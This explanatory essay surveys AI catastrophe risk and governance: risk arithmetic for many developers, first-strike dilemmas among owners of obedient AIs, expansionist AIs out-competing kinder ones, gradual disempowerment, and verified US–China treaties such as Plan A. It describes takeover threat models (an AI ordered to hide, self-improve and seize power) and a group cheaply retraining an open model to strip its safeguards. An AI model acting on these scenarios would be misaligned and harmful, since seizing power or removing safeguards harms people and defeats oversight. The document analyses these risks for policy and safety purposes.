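An accident can belong to Type 2a if people risk it because of competition. Suppose Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. AI companies that race toward superintelligence while admitting that it could be disastrous are in much the same position. Bostrom points out that in such a race, one actor's decision to be more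 careful may not help much.

Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would also help little. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would lower the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a new weapon would take one such person or thousands, and for most of that range, half as many people would still be enough.

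Protective technology can close a vulnerability, so Bostrom wants people to delay dangerous inventions and speed up those that guard against them. For vulnerabilities that last, he sees only two general remedies: policing good enough to catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. He admits that either could help a despotic regime entrench itself. Both would take years to set up, while a discovery that anyone could misuse might leave only days to respond.

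### How the number of actors changes the risk

The risk from AI depends on how many companies and governments can build a catastrophic system, as well as on how careful each of them is. In an invented example, each actor has a 0.5% chance per year of releasing such a system. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one release in *T* years with *n* actors is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^(*nT*).

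With 20 actors, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is 63%, although each actor has a 95% chance of getting through the decade without one. With five actors, the chance is 22%. If one of the 20 aligns all its systems perfectly and the rest carry on as before, the chance falls only from 63% to 61%.

| Invented case | Chance of a catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| 20 independent actors | 63% |
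| 20 actors, one of which is perfectly safe | 61% |
| 5 independent actors | 22% |
| 20 actors, each one's risk falling by a fifth every year | 36% |
| 20 actors who share methods that may be good or bad | 26% |
| 20 actors, with defenders stopping nine releases in ten | 10% |

Real failures would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods. The 26% in the table assumes a 90% chance that the shared methods are good, with a risk per actor of 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance that they are bad, with a risk of 4.1%. The average risk is still 0.5% a year, but failures would be more likely to happen together, so the chance of having none is higher. However, if the methods are bad, a catastrophe within ten years is almost certain, and the systems meant to contain a rogue AI would probably have the same flaw.

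Learning would help more steadily. If every actor's risk fell by a fifth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 39%, however long the period lasted. But the number of actors is unlikely to stay at 20 as AI of any given ability becomes cheaper to build. If that number grew by a quarter each year, the added risk from newcomers would cancel the improvement, and the ten-year total would be 63% again.

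Defence makes the largest difference in the table, but the defenders would have to keep stopping nine releases in ten for the whole decade, while the systems they faced became more capable.

### Whether defence can keep pace

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning individual AI systems to protecting cities from fire by making matches safe. People protect cities with building codes, better materials, alarms and inspections, and in 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Aligning one system may work briefly, but others, including armed forces and companies with a good commercial reason, will build systems without the same restrictions.

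Restrictions are also easy to remove once other people have a copy of a model. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The makers of Evo 2, an openly released model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data. Nielsen thinks others could quickly undo this precaution by training the model on those viruses.

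Nielsen thinks the underlying problem is that any deep understanding of the world has both good and bad uses. Gene therapy and biological weapons, for example, both need viruses that can evade the immune system. AI that speeds up science would therefore uncover dangers along with cures. Protection may not arrive as quickly, because it often requires a whole society to act, and institutions change more slowly than technology.

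Whether defenders can cope depends on the resources each side has and on how much it takes to stop an attack compared with mounting one. Suppose defenders control 99 times as much computing power as attackers. They have nearly ten times what they need if stopping an attack takes ten times as much computing power as mounting one, but only about a tenth of what they need if it takes a thousand times as much.

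This ratio surely varies between fields. A software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer at almost no cost, so better AI might eventually leave attackers with few flaws to exploit. Nobody can update human bodies like that, and Bostrom suspects that there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions. Attackers can choose the field in which defence is weakest, so a world that was safe from AI hackers could still be vulnerable to an engineered disease.

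In an earlier essay, Nielsen gives what he considers the best skeptical reply. Humanity has mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. For every failure such as asbestos or leaded gasoline, existing institutions have made thousands of other inventions acceptably safe. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Governments can control access to dangerous equipment, police can watch for plots, and both will have advanced AI to help them.

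Nielsen expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term. It works best when harm is quick, obvious and costly to whoever caused it, as a plane crash is for an airline, and badly when harm stays hidden for years or falls on outsiders. The skeptics have a good case that defenders will handle most misuse and accidents, since defenders will usually have more resources and can learn from small failures, but that case is much weaker for a danger with no small failures to learn from.

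### Obedient AI in many hands

Some alignment researchers fear the world would be in danger even if every advanced AI did exactly what its owner told it. They expect the first AGIs to follow orders instead of pursuing their own view of what is good. Obedience is probably easier to build, lets people correct mistakes, and suits the people who run AI projects.

The owner of the first aligned system could try to use it to prevent anyone else from building strong AI. But if AI improves fairly gradually, this system will have no miraculous weapon. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. Many owners would not dare to try this, though a government might.

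Obedient AIs would then spread, and some could improve themselves. Eventually somebody might order one to hide, build its own factories, become more capable in secret and take over. Other owners could anticipate this, and if whoever strikes first is likely to win, even an owner who wants peace has a reason to attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the others, although all would do better if they all cooperated. The owners may get only one turn, and their number would keep growing.

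Some invented payoffs illustrate how fear of an attack could lead to one. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each owner, a successful strike is worth 1.5, and defeat is worth 0. If a strike succeeds half the time, it is worth 0.75 on average. An owner who waits gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 otherwise, so striking becomes the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds 25%. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of attacking, waiting is still better with five rivals but not with six.

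Striking first is less attractive if the victim can retaliate. If a strike succeeded only one time in ten, it would be worth 0.15, and striking would make sense only if an owner were more than 85% sure of being attacked. Bostrom describes a similar change in the Cold War. Early American war plans leaned toward striking first in a crisis, but by the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. A few states with superintelligent AI might deter one another in the same way, perhaps by keeping well-protected backup systems.

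More players might strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would have everyone else as an enemy. But this works only if the others can identify the attacker and respond. A state can usually trace a missile to the country that launched it, but it may be unable to trace a cyberattack or a weapon from a hidden factory in time to respond.

Critics also see a contradiction in the argument. If whoever attacks first wins, then the owner of the first AGI should be able to stop all the others, so stopping them cannot be as hard as the argument claims. One answer is that an attack may be possible but would kill many people, so decent people hold off until someone less decent attacks. Another is that attacking may become easier as AI improves. Either answer would remove the contradiction, but each adds an assumption, and both depend on attackers having a large advantage.

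The most hopeful objection is that every owner would have superhuman advice. If an arms race was clearly heading for disaster, an AI that served its owner well would warn them, and it might find agreements that no human diplomat had thought of. Proponents of the argument accept that a handful of AI powers could probably survive for a while. They hope that the first leaders to deal with a superhuman AI will see the danger, agree to stop the spread and share the benefits widely. Such advice would work for leaders who fear losing, but a leader who expects to win has less reason to take it.

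### When AI develops slowly and is fairly kind

A world of many AIs could go wrong even without war. In one scenario, AI improves gradually and superintelligent systems care somewhat about people. Experiments on weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones, and defences catch every AI that tries to seize power. However, nobody has fully solved alignment, and no authority can overrule all the others. One pessimistic guess is that most biological humans would still die, or gradually die out, within about 10 to 80 years.

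The reason is natural selection. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, so some will probably end up wanting to expand as fast as they can, and their copies will inherit that aim. AIs that leave the Earth alone, or use some of their resources for people, expand more slowly.

In an invented example, a group of expansionist AIs begins with 1% of all resources and reinvests all its gains, so its holdings double each round. The other 99% belongs to AIs whose holdings grow by only half each round, because they reinvest half their gains and spend the rest on people and other things they value. After 16 rounds, the expansionists own half of all resources.

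Both groups can grow without taking anything from people while the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. When that runs out, the Earth becomes a tempting source of more. Colonial powers that saw themselves as decent repeatedly took land from weaker peoples because they could and because it was useful. Superintelligent AIs would also live much faster than people, so their culture could change as much in one year as human culture does in hundreds or thousands.

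An obvious objection is that the kinder AIs start with 99% of the resources and can see the problem as well as anyone. They could agree to forbid unlimited expansion, and would probably be better than people at making such agreements and checking that everyone kept them. They could also expand as fast as their rivals and wait until later to use what they gain. Alignment researchers use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the general idea that one group can copy any other group's way of gaining influence.

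The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it always holds. He asks whether good values can compete in the long run with "locust-like" ones that favor growth and power for their own sake, even in a world that has solved alignment. An AI that puts off everything it cares about in order to keep up may become locust-like itself. It also cannot put off meeting people's need for food and air, although this would take very few resources.

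However, selection may work less well on AIs than on living things, because an AI can check that its copies share its goals. If most AIs do this from the start and act together before the expansionists grow strong, people could be safe for a very long time. The example shows how much depends on early coordination among AIs that still care about people, but it gives no reason to think that this coordination will fail.

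A lasting safeguard would have to be powerful enough to stop every dangerous outbreak and wise enough to allow good kinds of change. Some critics think it is a mistake to aim for something so ambitious. A person who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done harm if people had tried to impose it by force. These critics would rather deal with the problems they can already see, including the risk that a few people gain permanent control.

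They are right to distrust detailed plans, especially ones that give somebody enormous power before anyone knows how to use it well. But their example also shows how long muddling through can take. People had more than two centuries to adapt to steam power and its consequences, and they could stop or change their machines whenever they liked. The pessimists accept that humanity might muddle its way to good safeguards, but insist that it must do so before AIs that do not care about people control most of the resources.

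### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence even if no AI was hostile or unusually expansionist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. As AI takes over the work and thought, that need disappears, and votes and purchases may lose much of their force as well.

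An employer who replaces staff with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, and one who refuses may go out of business. The richest companies can then press for laws that favor AI, which makes them richer still. Aligning each AI with its owner does not prevent this, because the AIs may obey their owners throughout. Bostrom would call this a Type 2b vulnerability, because the harm comes from many small decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them.

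States that live on oil money offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that a model processes), points out that such states earn most of their income from oil rather than their citizens' labor, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. States that lived on AI taxes might behave the same way. The paper weakens its case by falsely claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it was already one before it found the oil, which supports the paper's advice to pass an AI tax while governments still depend on their citizens.

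The process could begin well before AI replaces people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Teams that work faster or better may win even if their work reflects human values less well. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from what people care about, even with a person involved in every piece of it. The study presents this as a possibility and does not measure such a drift in the economy.

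People can depend on AI without being disempowered, just as they depend completely on electricity but still have a say in how power companies operate. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people lose both real influence over civilization's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. They add that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout, and that officials could keep their formal authority after it stopped having any effect. This would make the loss hard to notice in time.

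Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so society moves toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Yet people organize, demand new laws and resist technologies they dislike. They also act on what they expect. A rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Likewise, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause great upheaval before any AI is able to take over. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a social singularity.

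This makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely, but the opposition might not win, and the conflict might not leave people safer. Timing matters a great deal, because a strike can force an employer to negotiate while the employer still needs workers, and a government has to listen to mass protests while its police and soldiers are human.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different case against worrying about gradual disempowerment. It puts the danger, as a guess, at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from catastrophic misalignment. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do better at getting them what they want. It adds that people could respond if things began to go wrong.

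People already hand decisions to doctors and pilots, and handing over a decision is much less worrying if they can take it back. Honest AI advisers could also warn voters that they were losing influence long before most voters noticed. But a clear warning is not always enough. Governments have had strong scientific advice about climate change for decades and have still done too little. People would have the best chance of acting on a warning if it came while employers and governments still needed them.

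## International agreements to hold back superintelligence

A country that limits its own AI companies gains little time if companies elsewhere carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose a worldwide halt led by the two powers. The AI Futures Project also wants a worldwide agreement, but one that lets research continue slowly and in public.

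### Why each side is tempted to race

Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. In the invented payoffs below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains its companies | China lets them race |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains its companies | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| US lets them race | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

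Each government does best if both hold back, because unaligned AI is dangerous even to the country that builds it. But a government that holds back alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that China restrains its companies, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above 50%. Two governments that would both prefer a safe pause may therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

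Verification helps because it gives a government time to respond to cheating. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheater then usually gets 3 instead of 7, and a government that kept its word usually gets 3 instead of 0. Restraint is now the better choice if *p* is above about 4%.

Some officials may care more about winning. Without inspections, a government that values winning alone at 12 instead of 7 will race whatever it expects its rival to do. With the same inspections as before, it will hold back if *p* is above about 5%. So the two governments need very little trust in each other and need not be equally afraid of misaligned AI. But they need to detect cheating in time to respond, which gets harder the faster a cheater could reach superintelligence.

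### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which governments follow the group's Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the American government makes only good decisions in the scenario, while everyone else acts in their own interest and cheats when that helps them.

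The two countries make their deal in 2029. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Each side declares where its AI chips are, and the whole world stops training new models while the governments negotiate the details. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, inspectors would probably enforce this pause by checking that data centers only run existing models.

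The governments then take joint control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Officials trace older chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centers where the other country's auditors can see how the chips are used. Each country, rather than a global regulator, regulates its own companies, and other countries can check that it does.

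When training resumes, companies have to publish their research, including their model designs and their training and alignment methods. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods and object. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, because terrorists could strip the safeguards from a public copy and a covert project could use it to speed up its own work. Customers' queries are also meant to stay private. Since no company can keep a better training method to itself, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.

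The deal forbids the very fast progress that could come from AI automating its own research. Governments cap how capable models may be and raise the cap together. They also try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that most progress comes from more computing power, which inspectors can count. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use it for safety research. In 2040, once they trust the results, they allow superintelligence to be built.

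Even this would be a very fast change by ordinary standards. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37. The rest live on a public dividend funded by enormous growth.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement fails. Because the world keeps building data centers throughout the 2030s, a new race would go much faster than the old one. The governments therefore put the new data centers where a rival can destroy them without starting a world war, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". A country's chips would also need regular permission messages from its rival to keep working.

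Alexander gives several reasons for not going even more slowly. Arms control treaties eventually lapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown would also give a covert project more time to succeed. As chips and algorithms improve, people could eventually train dangerous AI on hardware that a university can afford, and no inspector could keep track of it.

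The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He thinks that under current conditions, AI would more likely than not turn on people. If the risk is 50% without the plan and 15% with it, a 5 to 20% chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points. If these guesses are roughly right, that is a large effect for one policy, but most of the risk remains.

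### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would check that declared data centers were doing only what their owners claimed, and would look for undeclared ones. Chips are the natural thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large clusters of chips are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that the computing power used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

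Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. Alexander estimates that officials could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both estimates come from supporters of the plan, and both rely on the biggest sites using as much electricity as a city and on manufacturers knowing who bought their chips.

A figure as precise as 98.5% deserves some suspicion, because officials cannot know they have found that share of China's chips unless they know roughly how many there are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes that question as unanswered, despite its importance for American export controls. Factory records would help a great deal, but China would have to provide honest records for the chips it makes itself, and smuggled chips are poorly documented.

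Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips can be a large number. AI Futures projects that by the start of 2029, the world will have computing power equivalent to about 200 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. If 1.5% of that went missing, it would be the equivalent of three million H100s. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

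The monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with what it protects. The estimated cost is several billion dollars for the first installation, plus 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data center, which would be $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, expects it to take one or two years. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 1, 2026), a LessWrong writer who disclaims expertise says the tools are not ready to deploy. Under a treaty signed today, governments would probably have to shut data centers down and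 rely on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. That would cut off customers as well as researchers, so a treaty would be much less disruptive if the tools were finished first.

### A complete halt

*AI 2040* uses the name Plan S for shutting down frontier development altogether. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that works out this idea in detail. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what developers used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody outside a monitored site could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

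The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would then need permission to train it. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The MIRI researchers think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

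They would lift the restrictions only once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, which could take decades. Governments would use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries that refused to join, and could go further by disrupting a project heading for superintelligence.

The two groups disagree mainly about how long a deal would last and whether stronger AI would help with safety. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's authors as expecting that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. They think the world would then resume the race having made less progress on alignment than it would have made with better AI. MIRI's researchers do not trust early AGI with alignment work and think governments should halt development before the dangerous systems exist. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research,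 governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

That argument has become stronger since the researchers made it in 2025, but it also makes their treaty harder to carry out. Models already lead part of the research at Anthropic. If a treaty signed now restricted only training, companies could still use those models to look for better algorithms. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor how companies use existing models, which the MIRI researchers acknowledge would be more invasive.

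### Sabotage and the fallback plans

Governments could also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centers. Expecting sabotage would discourage states from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors distrust a moratorium that nobody can verify, because a country that stopped would not know whether its rivals had stopped too.

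Sabotage has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. But rivals still have to find the project, agree on when it has become intolerable, and reach it in time. A country that expects sabotage will bury or scatter its data centers, which makes them harder for everyone to monitor. Sabotage also only delays a project, since the victim can rebuild, and the delay helps safety research only if somebody decides to use the extra time for it.

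Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, sorted the alternatives by how much political will they require. His Plans A to D appear below, with a full halt added at the top.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| S | All countries stop frontier development | Possibly decades |
| A | The US, China and others, under a verified deal | About ten years |
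| B | The US government, which protects the American lead and spends it on safety | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | Several months |
| D | Nobody, though a small group of worried staff works on safety | Little or none |

Dario Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by 6 to 12 months. So for most of Plan B's range, the US government would first have to widen the lead with chip controls or sabotage. Anthropic's voluntary waits are a small part of Plan C. The domestic rules Amodei wants would bring the United States somewhat closer to Plan B.

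Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will cut corners. None of the fallback plans would remove that fear.

### Covert projects and better algorithms

The obvious way to cheat on Plan A is to hide some chips before the deal begins. The scenario assumes that a well-prepared covert project could get the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, which it estimates is at most one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It gives such a project about a 10% chance of building AI better than top experts before 2040 without anyone noticing.

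That estimate depends on how much the hidden project can learn from everyone else. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year and the improvements leaked, a project with a thirtieth of the leaders' old computing power would match their old models in about three years. If governments held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than eight years. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research therefore weakens its defense against covert projects. Plan A accepts this because openness makes unsafe work easier to see, and it tries to limit the harm by slowing algorithmic progress and keeping model weights secret.

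A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* thinks sharing research openly could be fatal, because researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Inspecting data centers would then no longer help. The commenter would let only people with security clearances learn advanced methods, treat passing those methods on as a serious crime, and station American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories.

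One reply is that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it secretly, so the deal would hold only if both were convinced that using it would be a disaster. One of the scenario's authors adds that people who cannot discuss AI research freely will be worse at judging whether it is safe. Another participant estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power, which would leave little for small groups to discover. If that is right, limits on data centers also slow the search for algorithms. This does little to address the commenter's worry, which is about a single exceptional discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone saved about two years of ordinary progress.

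Another participant in the discussion prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance slowly, and guesses that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### If the deal collapses

AI Futures puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50%. Whether Plan A makes people safer therefore depends a lot on what a collapse would be like. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings to study it.

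In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would be about 5^2 = 25 times as fast as one before the deal, so what would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, an explosion would be about 5^4 = 625 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could start using them at once.

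This weakens the case for restraint in the payoff table. Inspectors who need a week to confirm a violation are good enough if superintelligence is a year away, but useless if it is a day away. A government that fears it would learn of a violation too late may decide to cheat first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI progress would be without a deal. Davidson says that if a race today would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if progress today would be gradual, with a 10% risk of extinction, the deal could create an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise happen.

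Plan A requires each side to destroy the other's data centers when the deal ends, and to accept losing its own. Davidson doubts that a government would give the order. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, China would not destroy America's data centers, because it would lose its own in return. To stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure not to destroy an economy would be far greater.

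As one remedy, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm would be ruinous, and it would give machines control over most of the world's wealth when the purpose of the deal is to avoid trusting AI too early.

Davidson leans toward a different order, in which governments first ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this went badly, they could still add computing power later, whereas nobody will want to tear down data centers once they are making money. This order has two drawbacks. Large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small, efficient models whose reasoning they can't, and better software is more likely to leak to covert projects. Still, Davidson makes a good case for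 keeping the option to change course when so little is known about which path is safer.

### Disputes and false alarms

Even countries that keep to the deal will disagree about what is dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators think it is fine, so the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree. A LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. The critic doubts that a country would let its rival cripple its economy without first knowing how the two would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

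Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. A country with hidden missile submarines can wait to find out what is happening, but a data center in Mongolia would be an expensive hostage. If either side suspected that the deal was about to fail, it might seize or destroy the other's sites while it still could. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with views of their own.

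The start of a secret intelligence explosion could be harder to detect than a missile launch, which shows up on radar, because experts might disagree about whether it was happening. The critic on LessWrong adds that a government could use the threat of destruction for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

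China may also not want the deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, electricity production and industrial robots, so its leaders may not believe they are about to lose everything. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but replies that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whoever is behind gains most from a tie. Davidson warns that the deal would raise China's share of the world's computing power from about 8% to 20% and give it the best algorithms, so China could win if the deal failed and the data centers survived.

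Kokotajlo's favorite comparison for cooperation between the United States and China on AI is the American-Soviet alliance in World War II. The two countries had been enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, yet their staffs planned the war together every day. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact about AI. However, the wartime allies were already fighting a common enemy, while many American and Chinese officials still doubt that superintelligence is coming.

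### Surveillance and the abuse of power

The same inspections that reveal a secret training run could let a government read what people ask their AI. According to the LessWrong critic, Plan A gives inspectors physical access to nearly all AI use in readable form. The plan lets some companies serve customers without storing their conversations, but caps this strictest form of privacy at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, compared with 100 billion without that protection. If people come to use AI to run their businesses and political campaigns, a government with this access would know more about its citizens than any government ever has. Each government could also quietly drop the privacy rules without breaking the part of the deal that its rival cares about.

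In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the comparison with Orwell and recalls a Washington insider's frustration with technology people who thought enforcing ordinary regulation would take a world dictatorship. This is a fair answer about counting chips, because governments already track uranium and a chip's location doesn't reveal what its user typed. It doesn't address the worry that others could read what people do with AI.

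The plan's author says it would still work with much more private use, and asks the critic which alternative would be less open to abuse. Scher and colleagues also compare an agreement with the alternative, and think that without one, between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, with little to stop them from keeping power forever. They would keep the authorities' powers narrow and have several countries share control of them.

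Both replies are reasonable if superintelligence is close, because a handful of company executives with a superintelligence would be more dangerous than inspectors with too much access. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has no reason to accept the risk from inspectors. Either way, outside enforcement of the privacy rules needs to be as strong as enforcement of the limits on training, and in Plan A it is currently much weaker.

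### Diplomacy in 2026

Actual diplomacy between the United States and China has aimed for much less than either treaty. In 2026 it includes a hotline for AI incidents, which would be useful in a case like the July attack, when OpenAI took more than a week to recognize its own agents. If agents like those broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not let either government check whether the other is racing, because each side chooses what to tell the other.

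Chip controls are a more forceful policy, and they both help and hinder an agreement. Since November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers, even outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such rules help officials learn where chips are and who uses them, information that any treaty would need. They may also persuade China that it is losing and should negotiate. But China has little reason to reveal smuggled chips while the United States is trying to take them away, and the controls encourage it to build factories that American inspectors cannot see into.

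Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He thinks useful early steps include chip tracking, whistleblower protections, and a rule that companies use about 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. He also wants the government either to enforce its export controls or to repeal them. Either choice would reduce smuggling, so inspectors would have fewer missing chips to find.

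## Using AI for safety research and defence during the transition

Pacing rules and treaties would gain time for safety work, but few people know how to do it. In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI should do much of the work. AI could help people build stronger systems safely, judge how dangerous the next system would be, and hold back when the danger is too great.

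### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, people use AI they can trust for safety research and defence, which lets them safely use stronger AI for the same work. The strategy succeeds if the safety loop stays ahead of the capabilities loop or helps people slow it down. If only capabilities research benefits from AI labour, Carlsmith expects disaster, unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or governments hold AI back for a long time.

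This strategy works best in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety work enormously but could not disempower humanity even if it tried. A pause in the sweet spot is more useful than an earlier one, because AI can do safety work in the extra months. A later pause would mean working with systems that could take over if they chose to. Defences also widen the sweet spot. If most of the world's software had no exploitable flaws, for example, an AI would need to be much more capable before it could seize the computers it needed.

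There may be no sweet spot, if AI becomes really helpful only when it is already too dangerous. If there is one, it may be too short to use. A sweet spot covering what used to be a year of AI progress would last only about five weeks if AI research went ten times as fast. Carlsmith admits that people have good reason to distrust anyone who plans to advance AI quickly and stop just before it becomes too dangerous.

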